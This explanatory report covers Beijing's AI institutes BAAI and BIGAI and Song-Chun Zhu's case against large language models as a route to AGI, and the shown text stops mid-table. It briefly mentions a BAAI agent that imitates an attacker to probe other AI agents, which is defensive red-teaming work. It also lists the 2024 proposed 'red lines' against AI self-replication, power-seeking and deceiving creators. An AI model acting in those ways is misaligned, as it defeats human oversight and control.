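BAAI says Physis can reason about more than 50 complex physical scenarios, but there is no established test to verify this, as Wang acknowledged when he called for shared benchmarks. Data about physical contact is also scarce, and he expects a real breakthrough only after large numbers of robots start collecting it. A companion model, RoboBrain Orca, applies the same idea to robots.

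BAAI presented four agents at the same conference, and the China Securities Journal describes their uses:

- BAAI Cardiac Agent helps doctors interpret magnetic resonance scans of the heart.
- AREX helps scientists search the literature, design experiments, check results and write papers.
- SoulAgent is a personal assistant, which BAAI also used to make digital versions of its own experts.
- A biosecurity agent imitates an attacker who wants to obtain harmful proteins, in order to find weaknesses in other AI agents.

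Wang said the heart agent diagnoses disease as accurately as the best specialists at Anzhen Hospital in Beijing, which helped develop it. If the agent is as accurate at smaller hospitals, it would be valuable to patients, but it would not obviously be a step toward AGI. AREX comes closer, because an agent that could do research without much help might improve AI itself.

### FlagOS and the problem of many chips

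FlagOS is BAAI's free software for running AI models on different companies' chips. Most developers write for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. China has many chip designers, each with its own programming tools, so a model that runs well on one company's chip may need weeks of work to run on another's.

The difficulty is that a model is made up of basic calculations called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each operator needs code that suits the chip. BAAI's FlagGems is a library of operators written in Triton, an open programming language that is not tied to one chip. A compiler called FlagTree translates them for each type of hardware. Other parts of FlagOS divide a training job among many machines and pass data between different kinds of chip.

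A common layer would let developers connect each model and each chip once, so ten models and ten chips would need 20 adaptations instead of up to 100. In practice it saves less work than this, because general code often runs more slowly than code tuned for a particular chip. Chip companies also have to keep their part of the system up to date.

FlagOS closely matches the software that Beijing promised to support in measure 10 of its 2023 policy. The city announced FlagOS 2.0 at its technology forum in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026). A chip company has less reason to write software that makes it easy for customers to switch to a competitor, so it makes sense for a public institute to develop it.

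### How much did Zhipu and Moonshot get from BAAI?

The South China Morning Post calls BAAI the "cradle" of China's research on large language models. Two of the country's leading developers, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, have clear links to it. Tang Jie, who led WuDao, is the scientist behind Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who worked on WuDao as a young researcher, founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

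The best evidence of BAAI's influence is a 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the design that gave Zhipu's models their name. GLM learned by filling in missing stretches of text, one token at a time. Five of the paper's seven authors, including Tang, listed BAAI as an affiliation along with Tsinghua. Yang was also an author but did not list BAAI.

Neither company is simply a BAAI spin-off. Zhipu began in 2019 in Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua, before the WuDao project existed. By 2022 it was paying for GLM-130B's computing, and that model made the GLM series widely known. Yang had studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and had already co-founded another AI company. Moonshot trained its first Kimi model with private money and a different team, after he had left WuDao.

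BAAI deserves some credit for the origins of Zhipu and Moonshot because it gave researchers large computers, data and a reason to work together when few Chinese companies wanted to train large AI models. It appears to have contributed more to Zhipu than to Moonshot. It deserves very little credit for what either company has achieved since 2023, as both have had far more money since then and have changed their methods many times.

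In a 2025 interview that Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab (2025) summarized, Huang called start-ups a "by-product" and said BAAI should do what universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to do. The city may value start-ups more, given how much its officials care about the number of AI companies in Beijing.

### American sanctions and work on safety

In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations that officials consider a security risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernization. It says they developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

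The notice does not identify the models, the chips or any military customer, so outsiders cannot check the accusation, which BAAI rejected. Exporters now need a license to sell BAAI anything that American export rules cover, including some foreign products made with American technology. Officials will normally refuse these licenses. The bureau had put Zhipu and several related companies on the list two months earlier.

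The listing makes it harder for BAAI to obtain Nvidia's best chips and gives it another reason to develop its FlagOS software, though that work began before the listing. BAAI still has contact with foreign scientists, and two American winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, spoke at its 2026 conference. Beijing's mayor opened the previous conference in June 2025.

BAAI has been involved in AI safety almost from the start. In 2019 its ethics center, under Zeng Yi, published the Beijing AI Principles. The principles cover research, use and governance, and call for continuing study of the risks of AGI and superintelligence. DigiChina thought they might influence later Chinese rules, but called them vague.

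In March 2024 BAAI helped host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Huang and other BAAI leaders signed the resulting statement, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving its creators.

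These proposals for governments and developers had no means of enforcement, but they show that BAAI's leaders take the dangers of very capable AI seriously enough to say so in public with foreign colleagues. BAAI's 2026 biosecurity agent is a more practical contribution. Yet the conference where BAAI presented it also had sessions on AI "self-evolution", which is close to the first red line, and it is unclear how BAAI would decide when such research had gone too far.

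### Is BAAI still a frontier laboratory?

BAAI is not a leading developer of language models. The leading Chinese systems of 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. BAAI released its own language models, called Aquila, in 2023, but they never had the same influence. Even BAAI's Emu3 and Emu3.5 use the tool that divides text into tokens from Alibaba's Qwen models.

BAAI is stronger in models that combine text, images and video. In October 2025, its Emu3.5 nearly matched a leading Google product in BAAI's own tests, and the institute released it for free. But image generators improve quickly, and a research institute is unlikely to keep up with a company that has millions of paying users.

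BAAI's free tools have reached many more people than its largest models. The South China Morning Post reported more than 47 million downloads of BAAI's open models, compared with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3 series, which was then new. Much of BAAI's total probably came from BGE, a family of small models that help search software find passages with similar meanings, though the newspaper called all the downloaded models large language models. BGE is useful and very widely used, but it's a component for other people's products.

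BAAI has moved a long way from building China's biggest model toward shared tools and riskier research. In the interview that Geopolitechs published in English, Huang said the institute should prove that a method is possible, and companies should then invest much larger sums. Language models roughly followed this pattern after WuDao. It may be harder to repeat with world models, because large companies in China and the United States are already spending heavily on them.

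## What is BIGAI, and why does it reject large language models as the route to AGI?

BIGAI and BAAI both have Beijing's support, but the scientists who lead them disagree about how to reach AGI. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chair, expects a transformer to reach it by predicting the next token. Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's founder and director, has argued since ChatGPT came out that larger language models will never become AGI. In his view, they learn statistical patterns in text without understanding causes or having goals of their own. AI systems have since done things that his argument seemed to rule out, most clearly in mathematics. His doubts about their perception and judgment have held up better. Some of his claims, as he has worded them, can't be tested by any experiment.

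### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu has a doctorate from Harvard and became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He worked at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and won the Marr Prize, one of the main awards in his field. In September 2020, after 28 years in the United States, he moved back to China full time to set up BIGAI. According to BIGAI's brochure, the city of Beijing, the science ministry and the education ministry backed the institute. It occupies a Haidian office building that used to be the Silicon Valley Computer City, a computer parts market.

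Zhu, the most outspoken Chinese critic of large language models, is an establishment insider. Besides BIGAI, he runs Peking University's school of intelligence science and its AI institute, and he holds a chair at Tsinghua. He sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises China's leaders but does not pass laws. In 2025 the Party and the State Council named him a national model worker.

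Zhu's American funding became a political issue after he left. In January 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) and another House committee opened an inquiry into at least $30 million in federal grants for research he led, including $1.2 million that the Office of Naval Research gave in 2021 to a project he had once headed. McKenzie (2024) reports that he had joined a Chinese talent program in 2010, and The Washington Times (2024) described his later work as research "for the communist government". The committee's announcement contains no accusation of a crime. In BIGAI's brochure, Zhu says he went back to look for a unified theory of AI and to encourage exchange between Eastern and Western civilizations.

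### Laboratories and students

BIGAI divides its work with universities and companies. Professors and their students explore new ideas, the institute combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with companies turn those systems into products. Zhu holds senior posts in both academia and the institute, which makes it easier for him to steer students and engineers toward the same goal.

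In 2023 the central government's science ministry approved a national key laboratory that BIGAI and Peking University run together, with Zhu as its head. The laboratory's task is to connect sight, hearing and language in a single agent that can perceive, make decisions, learn and cooperate as people do. This describes a human-like machine more specifically than anything in the city plans, but the wording comes from BIGAI, and the ministry may have been more interested in the separate capabilities than in an agent that combines them.

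BIGAI also takes part in two city-level laboratories. One, with Tsinghua's automation department, works on robots, and the other covers AI safety and standards. In 2024 the safety laboratory's staff joined a national cyber-defense exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, where they used a platform that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The laboratory also advises on legislation, including a draft national AI law.

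The teaching programs may matter more than the laboratories. In 2021 Zhu set up special undergraduate classes at Peking University and Tsinghua, known as Tong classes after the first character of the Chinese word for "general". Peking University's class mixes science with the humanities and leads to a degree in AI. Tsinghua's is part of the automation department and focuses more on control theory and engineering. BIGAI describes the Peking University students as a future "ace army" for general AI.

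A joint doctoral program followed in 2023 with the education ministry's support. Each student has one supervisor at BIGAI and another at a participating university, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong University or the University of Science and Technology of China. Students can follow their own interests, but their research is supposed to help overcome the limits of AI's "big data paradigm". The ministry is therefore helping to train people to look for alternatives to the method that most of the industry uses. This is a fairly small commitment for the state, because graduates who have spent five years on vision and robots will be employable whether or not Zhu is right.

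### What Zhu thinks is missing

Zhu made his case again on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The science outlet 知识分子 published the text of his speech as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). He discussed the speech in an interview with Tencent Technology, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026).

Zhu calls language models tools for matching statistical patterns, because they learn by predicting the next token. He says they can converse fluently, but he thinks people are wrong to take fluency for understanding.

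Zhu's first objection is that large language models lack an understanding of causes. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. A system trained only on records of barometer readings and storms could predict storms well without learning this. Zhu thinks a language model is in roughly that position, because it has learned from text about the world without acting in it. In a 2025 book he compared it to a brain in a vat.

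Zhu also thinks language models lack motivation. They respond to requests, whereas people notice things, want things and decide what to do next. He believes that intelligence comes from this inner drive and that fitting a model to outside data cannot produce that drive.

If Zhu is right about both, making the model bigger will not help. He compares scaling to giving a student a huge pile of past exam papers. The student's marks may go up, but without a structure for knowledge and thought, the student gains no general ability. He also argues that each animal species has its own cognitive architecture, the way its mind is organized, and that no amount of training can take an animal beyond what that architecture allows. In his best-known version of the argument, which Hannas and colleagues quote, he compares China's work on large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the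 moon.

In the Tencent interview, he accepts that language models help with conversation, writing and coding, and he treats their commercial value as a separate question from whether they lead to AGI.

Zhu has three criteria for AGI, which he also set out in an interview in January 2025 that Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, summarized for the state-run outlet Economic View:

- It can do an unlimited range of tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance.
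- It generates its own tasks. Zhu uses a Chinese expression for a person who sees what needs doing, such as an assistant who notices a dripping tap and fixes it unasked.
- Values drive its behavior, so that it knows why it is acting and what it should and should not do.

He adds that an AGI needs physical common sense, an understanding of people, and values that fit human values and social norms. BIGAI tries to build these in from the start with its own design, the CUV framework.

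These criteria differ from the usual definition of AGI, which depends only on performance. A system that did every office job very well, but only on request, would meet the usual definition and fail Zhu's second criterion. A four-year-old comes closer to Zhu's idea because she invents her own games and has her own preferences, though she could do almost no adult work. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as AGI, and Zhu could be right that language models will never be AGI in his sense even if they end up doing most people's jobs.

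An agent that chooses its own tasks, as the second criterion requires, is harder to control than one that waits for instructions, so its safety depends heavily on its values, the third criterion. Zhu argues that trust between people rests on shared values and that people will need the same assurance from machines. Hannas and colleagues infer that this also has political appeal, because leaders who worry about what a language model might say could prefer a system with the Party's values built in. In the remarks they quote, Zhu talks about trust and about using AI safely in important parts of the economy, but doesn't mention censorship.

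### The "AGI race" as an American story

Much of Zhu's speech was about money and politics. He described a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, in which technology companies promise AGI, investors bid up their shares, and politicians present AI as a contest that America has to win. Money from all over the world then pays for American data centers, power lines and chip factories. Even if the bubble bursts, Zhu said, the United States will keep the infrastructure and the talent, much as it kept its fiber-optic networks after the dot-com crash.

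This is a plausible account of who benefits, but weak evidence about the technology. Investors lost fortunes on railways and early internet companies even though both technologies worked.

Zhu likewise attributes warnings about human extinction largely to AI start-ups that want to look powerful, and he accused Anthropic of using the supposed danger of its Mythos 5 model to attract investors. He added that safety and regulation still matter. Some companies may well profit from sounding alarming. However, Huang Tiejun and other BAAI leaders also signed the 2024 statement on "red lines" for AI, and they had no need to raise money for an American start-up.

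Zhu said that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and he took this as proof that countries need AI they control themselves. He may be right about that, but the example weakens his case against large language models, because officials would have little reason to keep a product from foreigners if they thought its power was mostly marketing.

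Zhu does see general AI as a competition between countries. In the 2025 interview he called it a struggle for "control of the narrative" and said China was fully capable of taking the initiative. The House committee quotes him as saying that if China leads in a "truly universal intelligence" it will win the international technology competition, and reports that he compared the AI race to the atomic bomb in military importance. He objects to running the race on American terms, in which the country with the most chips wins. This is a good argument to make to Chinese officials, who want technological self-reliance and cannot easily buy the best chips.

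Zhu also stands to gain from his argument. He complains that original research needing five or ten years of work struggles for support while investors chase trends, and BIGAI does that kind of research. In its brochure, the institute also invites investors in one of its companies to help create the next technology giant worth a trillion. These interests don't make his technical arguments wrong, but anyone who discounts OpenAI's claims because of its interests should discount Zhu's a little too.

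### Which Chinese scientists agree with him?

Many Chinese scientists share some of Zhu's doubts, but far fewer agree with his conclusion. Hannas and colleagues collected public statements by leading researchers for their 2025 study. The table shows what several of them criticized and what role they left for language models.

| Scientist | Main doubt | Place for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI | No cognitive architecture; weak causal and mathematical reasoning; nobody can interpret them | Not a route to AGI |
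| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | They do not copy the brain's structure or its evolution | He is building a general system from brain-like "spiking" networks instead |
| Shen Xiangyang, Peking University | Researchers do not know what intelligence is | The present technical route will not reach real intelligence |
| Li Wu, Beijing Normal University | They work differently from the brain | Adding parameters will not produce true intelligence |
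| Tang Jie, Tsinghua and Zhipu | Scaling has a long way to go but is not enough alone | Keep them, connect them to the physical world and learn from the brain |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | They waste computing power and do not truly understand the physical world | Combine them with physical principles and databases of explicit facts |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Their networks are much simpler than a brain, and training is costly | Help them grow toward general AI through bodies and brain-like learning |

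The people in the last three rows want to add to language models, and Tang has built some of China's best-known ones. Shen chairs the academic committee of the Peking University institute that Zhu runs, so he is not entirely independent of Zhu. The study also includes Huang Tiejun's views from before he came to put so much faith in prediction.

Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers by Chinese authors that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. The selection is a useful reading list but not a survey of opinion. Zhu is an author of six of the 24, and several others are about making language models work better, which researchers who believed in the models would also do. The study shows that serious Chinese scientists were looking for other routes to general AI,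 but not how many.

People who build the systems tend to be less interested in the argument. At an October 2026 discussion in Beijing that the managers of Zhongguancun Science City helped organize, the moderator asked whether AI for robots and the physical world might be only one part of the path to AGI. The technology outlet 甲子光年 (2026) published the transcript.

Sun Dengke, finance chief of the robot maker Galbot, asked whether language models would "eat" the specialized models that control robots. He expected them to divide the work instead, with a language model doing the slow reasoning and an embodied model handling quick perception and movement. A brilliant chemist, he said, may be worse than an experienced engineer at running equipment in a chemical plant. He thought a robot's language model might need about 1 trillion parameters, while Zhipu could soon be training models with 10 trillion.

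Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, disagreed. He said that using tools is as much a part of intelligence as solving equations, and that the two abilities will have to merge in one system if people want a machine without human limits. OpenAI's president had called the present the AGI era in September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, but Zhang would not. He said nobody has defined AGI clearly enough for that, and that answering questions and writing some code is nowhere near sufficient. A Chinese developer can agree with Zhu that today's models are not AGI and still expect later models to reach it.

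### The doubts about reasoning have failed

Zhu and several other critics said that language models were poor at logic and mathematics, which was a reasonable claim in early 2025. Hannas and colleagues wrote at the time that the models had no "reasoning engine", and that getting them to work step by step had improved their answers without solving the underlying problem.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone could verify it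 very quickly, but that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Zhu gave his speech after the first result and at about the time of the second.

The strongest example came later, on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, is whether some quantities that are easy to define, such as the permanent of a matrix, are impossible to compute with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

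These results answer the doubt quite directly. The models could not have copied the solutions from their training data, because no solutions existed. Lean also checks every step of a proof, so an argument that only sounded convincing would fail. The title of a 2023 paper that Zhu co-wrote describes language models as "semantic reasoners rather than symbolic reasoners", meaning that they rely on what words usually mean and handle bare symbols badly. But the models produced machine-checked proofs, which consist almost entirely of symbols and rules.

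Zhu could reply, with some justification, that the new systems are no longer plain language models. Developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before they reply, and give them tools. But the systems still grew out of language models, the route he called a dead end, and their developers did not need his cognitive architecture to get this far.

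### Scaling, and work that people pay for

Zhu's Everest comparison implies that progress along the present route will stop well short of the goal, but it had not stopped by November 2026. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Just over a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

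The agent still fell short on more than half of the projects, and every project was a job that a person had defined and a computer could deliver. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in a year is very hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only look capable. It also weakens Zhu's complaint that agents seldom get from a demonstration to real production.

An agent can do useful work without making a company more productive. At the October discussion, Zhao Jiehui, whose software company Deepexi has more than 400 large customers, said that employees with AI had more time to slack off while their companies were no more efficient. Zhao sells a product meant to fix this, but his observation fits Zhu's view that business results have lagged behind the excitement.

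Zhu's narrower claim, that scaling alone will not produce AGI, is almost impossible to test because developers have increased computing power and changed their training methods at the same time. If a future system is plainly AGI, Zhu can credit the new methods, and if progress stalls, supporters of scaling can blame a lack of computing power. According to Tencent Technology, the leading American laboratories expect gains from better architecture, better reasoning and combining text with other data, so it is unclear who still defends scaling alone.

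### Seeing, judging and knowing when you are wrong

Recent evidence better supports the doubts about the physical world. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

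This fits Zhang Yaqin's complaint about the physical world and Zhu's belief that seeing needs more than skill with language. It supports them only partly, because the best models got nearly everything right at the first attempt, and misreading a picture differs from misunderstanding a cause. A model could miscount the cups on a table and still know what will happen if someone pulls the tablecloth. The exam therefore doesn't show that models lack causal understanding. The mathematical proofs don't show that they have it either, because proofs don't involve physical events.

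Agents have also weakened the brain-in-a-vat comparison. A system that changes a program, runs it and sees what breaks is learning from the effects of its own actions, though only inside a computer. The comparison still partly holds for cloth, liquids and human bodies, and Sun's division of labor suggests that people who build robots agree.

The best evidence for Zhu's view concerns the models' judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying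 the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last habit supports the claim by Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, that language models do not know when or why they are wrong. The rest resembles what Zhu would predict of a system with no values of its own, because knowing which result is important, or when a draft is not good enough, requires some sense of what the work is for. But developers may simply have found judgment harder to train, because a model gets a clear signal of success in mathematics and not in research reports. The trial also covers only one organization's work, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analyzing a data center. This doubt remains, but it could prove wrong, as the one about mathematics did.

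Zhu's latest doubt is about social intelligence, which includes reading intentions, catching what people leave unsaid and understanding who is responsible for what. He calls it the last barrier to AGI and says that every current large model fails at it completely. That claim is too strong, since Hannas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to his general argument, note that GPT-4 had already improved on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states. A better question is whether a model could handle a long negotiation or a family quarrel, which is much less certain.

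### Claims that no test could settle

Some of Zhu's claims do not depend on what machines can do. In the Tencent interview he said that the industry mistakes outward performance for inner intelligence. Proving a famous theorem and holding down a job for a year are both outward performance. Critics who say that a system capable of these is "in essence" matching patterns, and lacks "true" understanding, have to name a task that pattern matching could never do. Otherwise no result could refute the claim. When critics did name such a task in mathematics, models eventually did it.

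Two of the three criteria for AGI are hard to verify. No finite test can show that a system can do unlimited tasks, although success on a long series of unfamiliar tasks would be fairly persuasive. Values are even harder to verify, because an observer can check whether a system behaves consistently and decently but cannot easily tell whether values or training produced the behavior.

The remaining criterion, self-generated tasks, is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can put the system in a room without instructions and see what it does. A skeptic could still say that an agent's goals are not its own if its developers put them there. That objection applies equally to a language model trained to be helpful and to BIGAI's TongTong, whose engineers chose its goals.

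## How is BIGAI's alternative supposed to work?

BIGAI wants to build an agent that starts with a set of values, learns how its surroundings work, and then gives itself tasks. Zhu expects such an agent to need far less data than a language model, because its designers give it built-in ways to reason about causes, goals and other people. BIGAI's researchers have published formulas for the main parts and a simulator for training the agent. They have explained what each part should do in more detail than how to build it at the scale of ordinary human life.

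### The crow and the parrot

Zhu compares language models to parrots, which can mimic many words, and AGI, his aim, to a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. He makes the comparison in a 2025 Science magazine feature that BIGAI and Peking University supported. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces the feature.

The crow example comes from an essay Zhu published in 2017. A wild crow in a Japanese city wanted to eat nuts it could not crack. It noticed that cars crushed nuts on the road, but the traffic made the pieces dangerous to collect. So it found a crossing with traffic lights, dropped its nuts there, and ate them when the cars stopped. It worked this out by combining its desire for the nuts with a few observations about cars and lights, without being shown thousands of examples.

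The story may overstate how clever crows are. In the 1990s, biologists watched crows drop walnuts on Californian roads and found that the birds did so no more often when a car was coming. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) cites firmer evidence from New Caledonian crows, which can bend a straight wire into a hook and use it to lift a bucket of food out of a pipe. Rooks, distant relatives of these crows, do not use tools in the wild but can in a laboratory. This suggests a general ability to work out what objects are good for.

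But evolution has already given a crow eyes, appetites and probably some expectations about how objects behave. An engineer who wants a machine to learn from equally few examples has to supply something similar, and much of BIGAI's theory is about what to supply.

### Small data, big task

*Dark, Beyond Deep* came out before BIGAI existed. Zhu wrote it with colleagues at UCLA and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. American military research agencies helped fund the work. Zhu and his coauthors criticize "big data for small tasks", in which developers train a network on huge numbers of labeled examples to do one narrow job. They propose "small data for big tasks", in which one system can do many jobs after seeing few examples. Zhu has argued for this since 2010, according to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at ICLR, a machine-learning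 conference.

An agent might need only a few examples if it looks for the right things. Most computer vision identifies what is in a picture and where it is. Zhu and colleagues want programs to also infer five things that do not appear in the pixels, which they call the "dark matter" of vision.

| Hidden quantity | What the agent has to infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What someone could do with an object | A wooden leg can do a hammer's job |
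| Physics | What will stand, fall, pour or break | A dog that seems to float is standing on a glass table |
| Intent | What someone is trying to achieve | A person reaching for a cup may want to fill it or to wash it |
| Causality | What makes something change | A switch turns on a light, whatever the switch looks like |
| Utility | Which outcomes someone prefers | People pass over one chair for another that is more comfortable |

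Zhu and colleagues treat causality as the foundation for the other four. They argue that all five carry over to new places better than appearance does. Chairs come in many shapes, for example, but every chair has to support a sitting person.

The paper reviews experiments on each quantity. In an experiment on function, a program was given one demonstration of someone choosing a tool to crack a nut. It then had to pick the best tool from a set of unfamiliar objects on a table, and it chose a wooden leg. The program had inferred the task's physical requirements, such as the force needed to break the shell, so it did not need an object that looked like a hammer.

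In work on physics, a model estimates how stable a tower of blocks is by running a rough simulation many times, each with slightly different guesses at the blocks' properties. The estimate is the share of runs in which the tower stays up. These estimates resemble people's, including some of their mistakes.

An experiment on causality had people and computer programs find every way to open a door by moving a set of levers. Later rooms looked different but followed the same causal pattern, and the final room had an extra lever. People reused what they had learned. Most of the programs that learned by trial and error did worse with earlier training than without it. Only one benefited, and only under one of the two causal patterns tested.

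This was good evidence that the learning programs of the time had not picked up the abstract pattern. It was a less fair test of learning from small data, because the people, unlike the programs, had a lifetime's experience of doors and levers.

The experiments also used separate programs, each built for its own kind of problem. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged this and presented the five quantities as neglected research directions rather than a finished design. In its later work, BIGAI tries to combine them in one agent.

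### Turning a scene into a graph

To reason about a kitchen, the agent needs a description that it can take apart and change. BIGAI uses graphs that break the kitchen down into areas, objects and parts, much as grammar breaks a sentence down into phrases and words.

Zhu's group often uses an "and-or graph" to store the possibilities. An "and" node lists parts that must all be present, and an "or" node lists alternatives. For example, making tea requires hot water *and* tea leaves, while the hot water can come from a kettle *or* a pan. Choosing one option at every "or" node produces a parse graph, which describes one particular scene or plan. The parse graph can also have links for relationships, such as "the stove heats the pot".

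The agent can learn some of these links by watching. In one study that Zhu and colleagues review, a program watched videos of people opening doors, turning on lights and using computers. At each step it added the causal link that would best explain what its current model did not. The links it scored highest matched those that people considered causal. Watching alone can mislead, as with the barometer and the storm, so the agent also needs to try things out.

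Some features of a scene change, such as whether a cup is full or a door is locked. Zhu's group calls these "fluents", an old term from Isaac Newton. They let Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, define a task without using words:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

φ = { s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, for i = 1, 2, …, k }

Here *s* is a complete state of the world, each *fᵢ* measures one feature of it, and *tᵢ* is the required value of that feature. φ is the set of all states that meet all *k* conditions. For the task of filling a cup, φ contains every state in which the cup is full, whichever way its handle points. If the goal were a single state, the agent would have to reproduce one exact arrangement of the room.

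The features can also describe what someone believes. If Anna has lost her keys, telling her where they are changes her belief without moving the keys. Peng and colleagues represent such beliefs as probabilities, so a social task has the same form as a physical one.

### What C, U and V do

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-wrote, gives BIGAI's fullest account of the agent. It describes an agent by three components and treats every possible agent as a point in a space with those components as coordinates.

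**U** is a set of "potential functions", which in practice means skills:

U = {u₁, u₂, …, u_N}

Each skill takes a scene *x* and returns something useful, such as the names of the objects in it, the mood of a speaker or a path across the room. A skill has adjustable parameters θ, which change as the agent learns, so at time *t* the set becomes:

U_t = {u₁,θ₁,t, u₂,θ₂,t, …, u_N,θ_N,t}

Only skills that meet a performance threshold count as active. A skill can be a neural network trained by the usual methods, so BIGAI's design can include neural networks without relying on one to be the whole mind.

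**V** is a set of value functions, each for something the agent might care about. He and colleagues arrange them in three tiers. The first, V₀, covers the agent's own needs, such as safety, comfort and cleanliness. V₊ covers dealings with other individuals, including reputation, privacy and responsibility. V₊₊ covers the good of a group or society. An agent moves up as it satisfies its lower needs, much as in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which Peng and colleagues cite. Other parameters record how much an agent cares about each value, so agents may differ on whether wealth or health comes first.

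**C** is the cognitive architecture, which connects skills to values. He and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. A value selector picks what matters most at the moment.
2. A skill selector picks skills that might help.
3. The agent uses those skills to build a parse graph of the present scene.
4. It generates target graphs, which describe future scenes that it expects to value more.
5. The path from the present graph to a target graph becomes a task, and an action policy carries it out.

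All three components change over time. Practice improves the skills in U, satisfied needs let V expand, and C's choices improve with experience. He and his colleagues ask whether this process ever settles, and compare the question to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will ever finish.

The cycle is BIGAI's answer to the problem of motivation. Peng and colleagues give the example of a hungry monkey below a banana tree. Hunger creates the goal of getting a banana. The monkey can't jump two meters straight up because of gravity, so it climbs. It needs no instructions, because the goal comes from V and the method from what it knows about trees and its own body.

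The letters can be confusing because economists use U for utility, or how much someone prefers an outcome, which BIGAI's scheme puts under V. BIGAI has also used U in two ways. Peng and colleagues define it as the agent's understanding of physical and social rules, while He and colleagues define it mainly as a set of skills. Understanding and skill overlap, but a program can have either without the other. For example, it could catch a ball without knowing any physics.

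### Reading other minds

An agent that lives among people has to guess what they want. BIGAI's researchers use "inverse planning". Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone has done and works back to the likely goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is the chance that a sensible person with that goal would act this way. The second is how likely the goal was to begin with. If someone walks past the door and the sofa toward the fridge, hunger or thirst becomes more likely, because a person who wanted to leave or sit down would have taken a shorter route.

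The same reasoning can reveal what an object is for. In another study that Zhu and colleagues review, a program analyzed blurred surveillance footage of people crossing a courtyard. It could not recognize a food truck or vending machine by sight, but it inferred what certain spots offered from the way people's paths bent toward them, as if the objects there were pulling people in. The phrase "potential functions" probably alludes to this comparison with physical forces.

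The method assumes that people act fairly rationally and are not pretending, and Zhu and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly. That assumption is reasonable when someone is fetching a drink but much less so in a negotiation or a practical joke, so an agent with only this model of other minds would be easy to fool.

### A small example

The following example is an illustration, with invented numbers and a simplified scoring rule. An agent enters a room and sees spilled milk on the floor and a toy on a high shelf. It gives each possible task a score:

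score = (weight of the value × expected gain × chance of success) − effort

The weight comes from V. The chance of success and the effort come from U, because they depend on how the world works and what the agent can do.

| Task | Value served | Gain | Chance of success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
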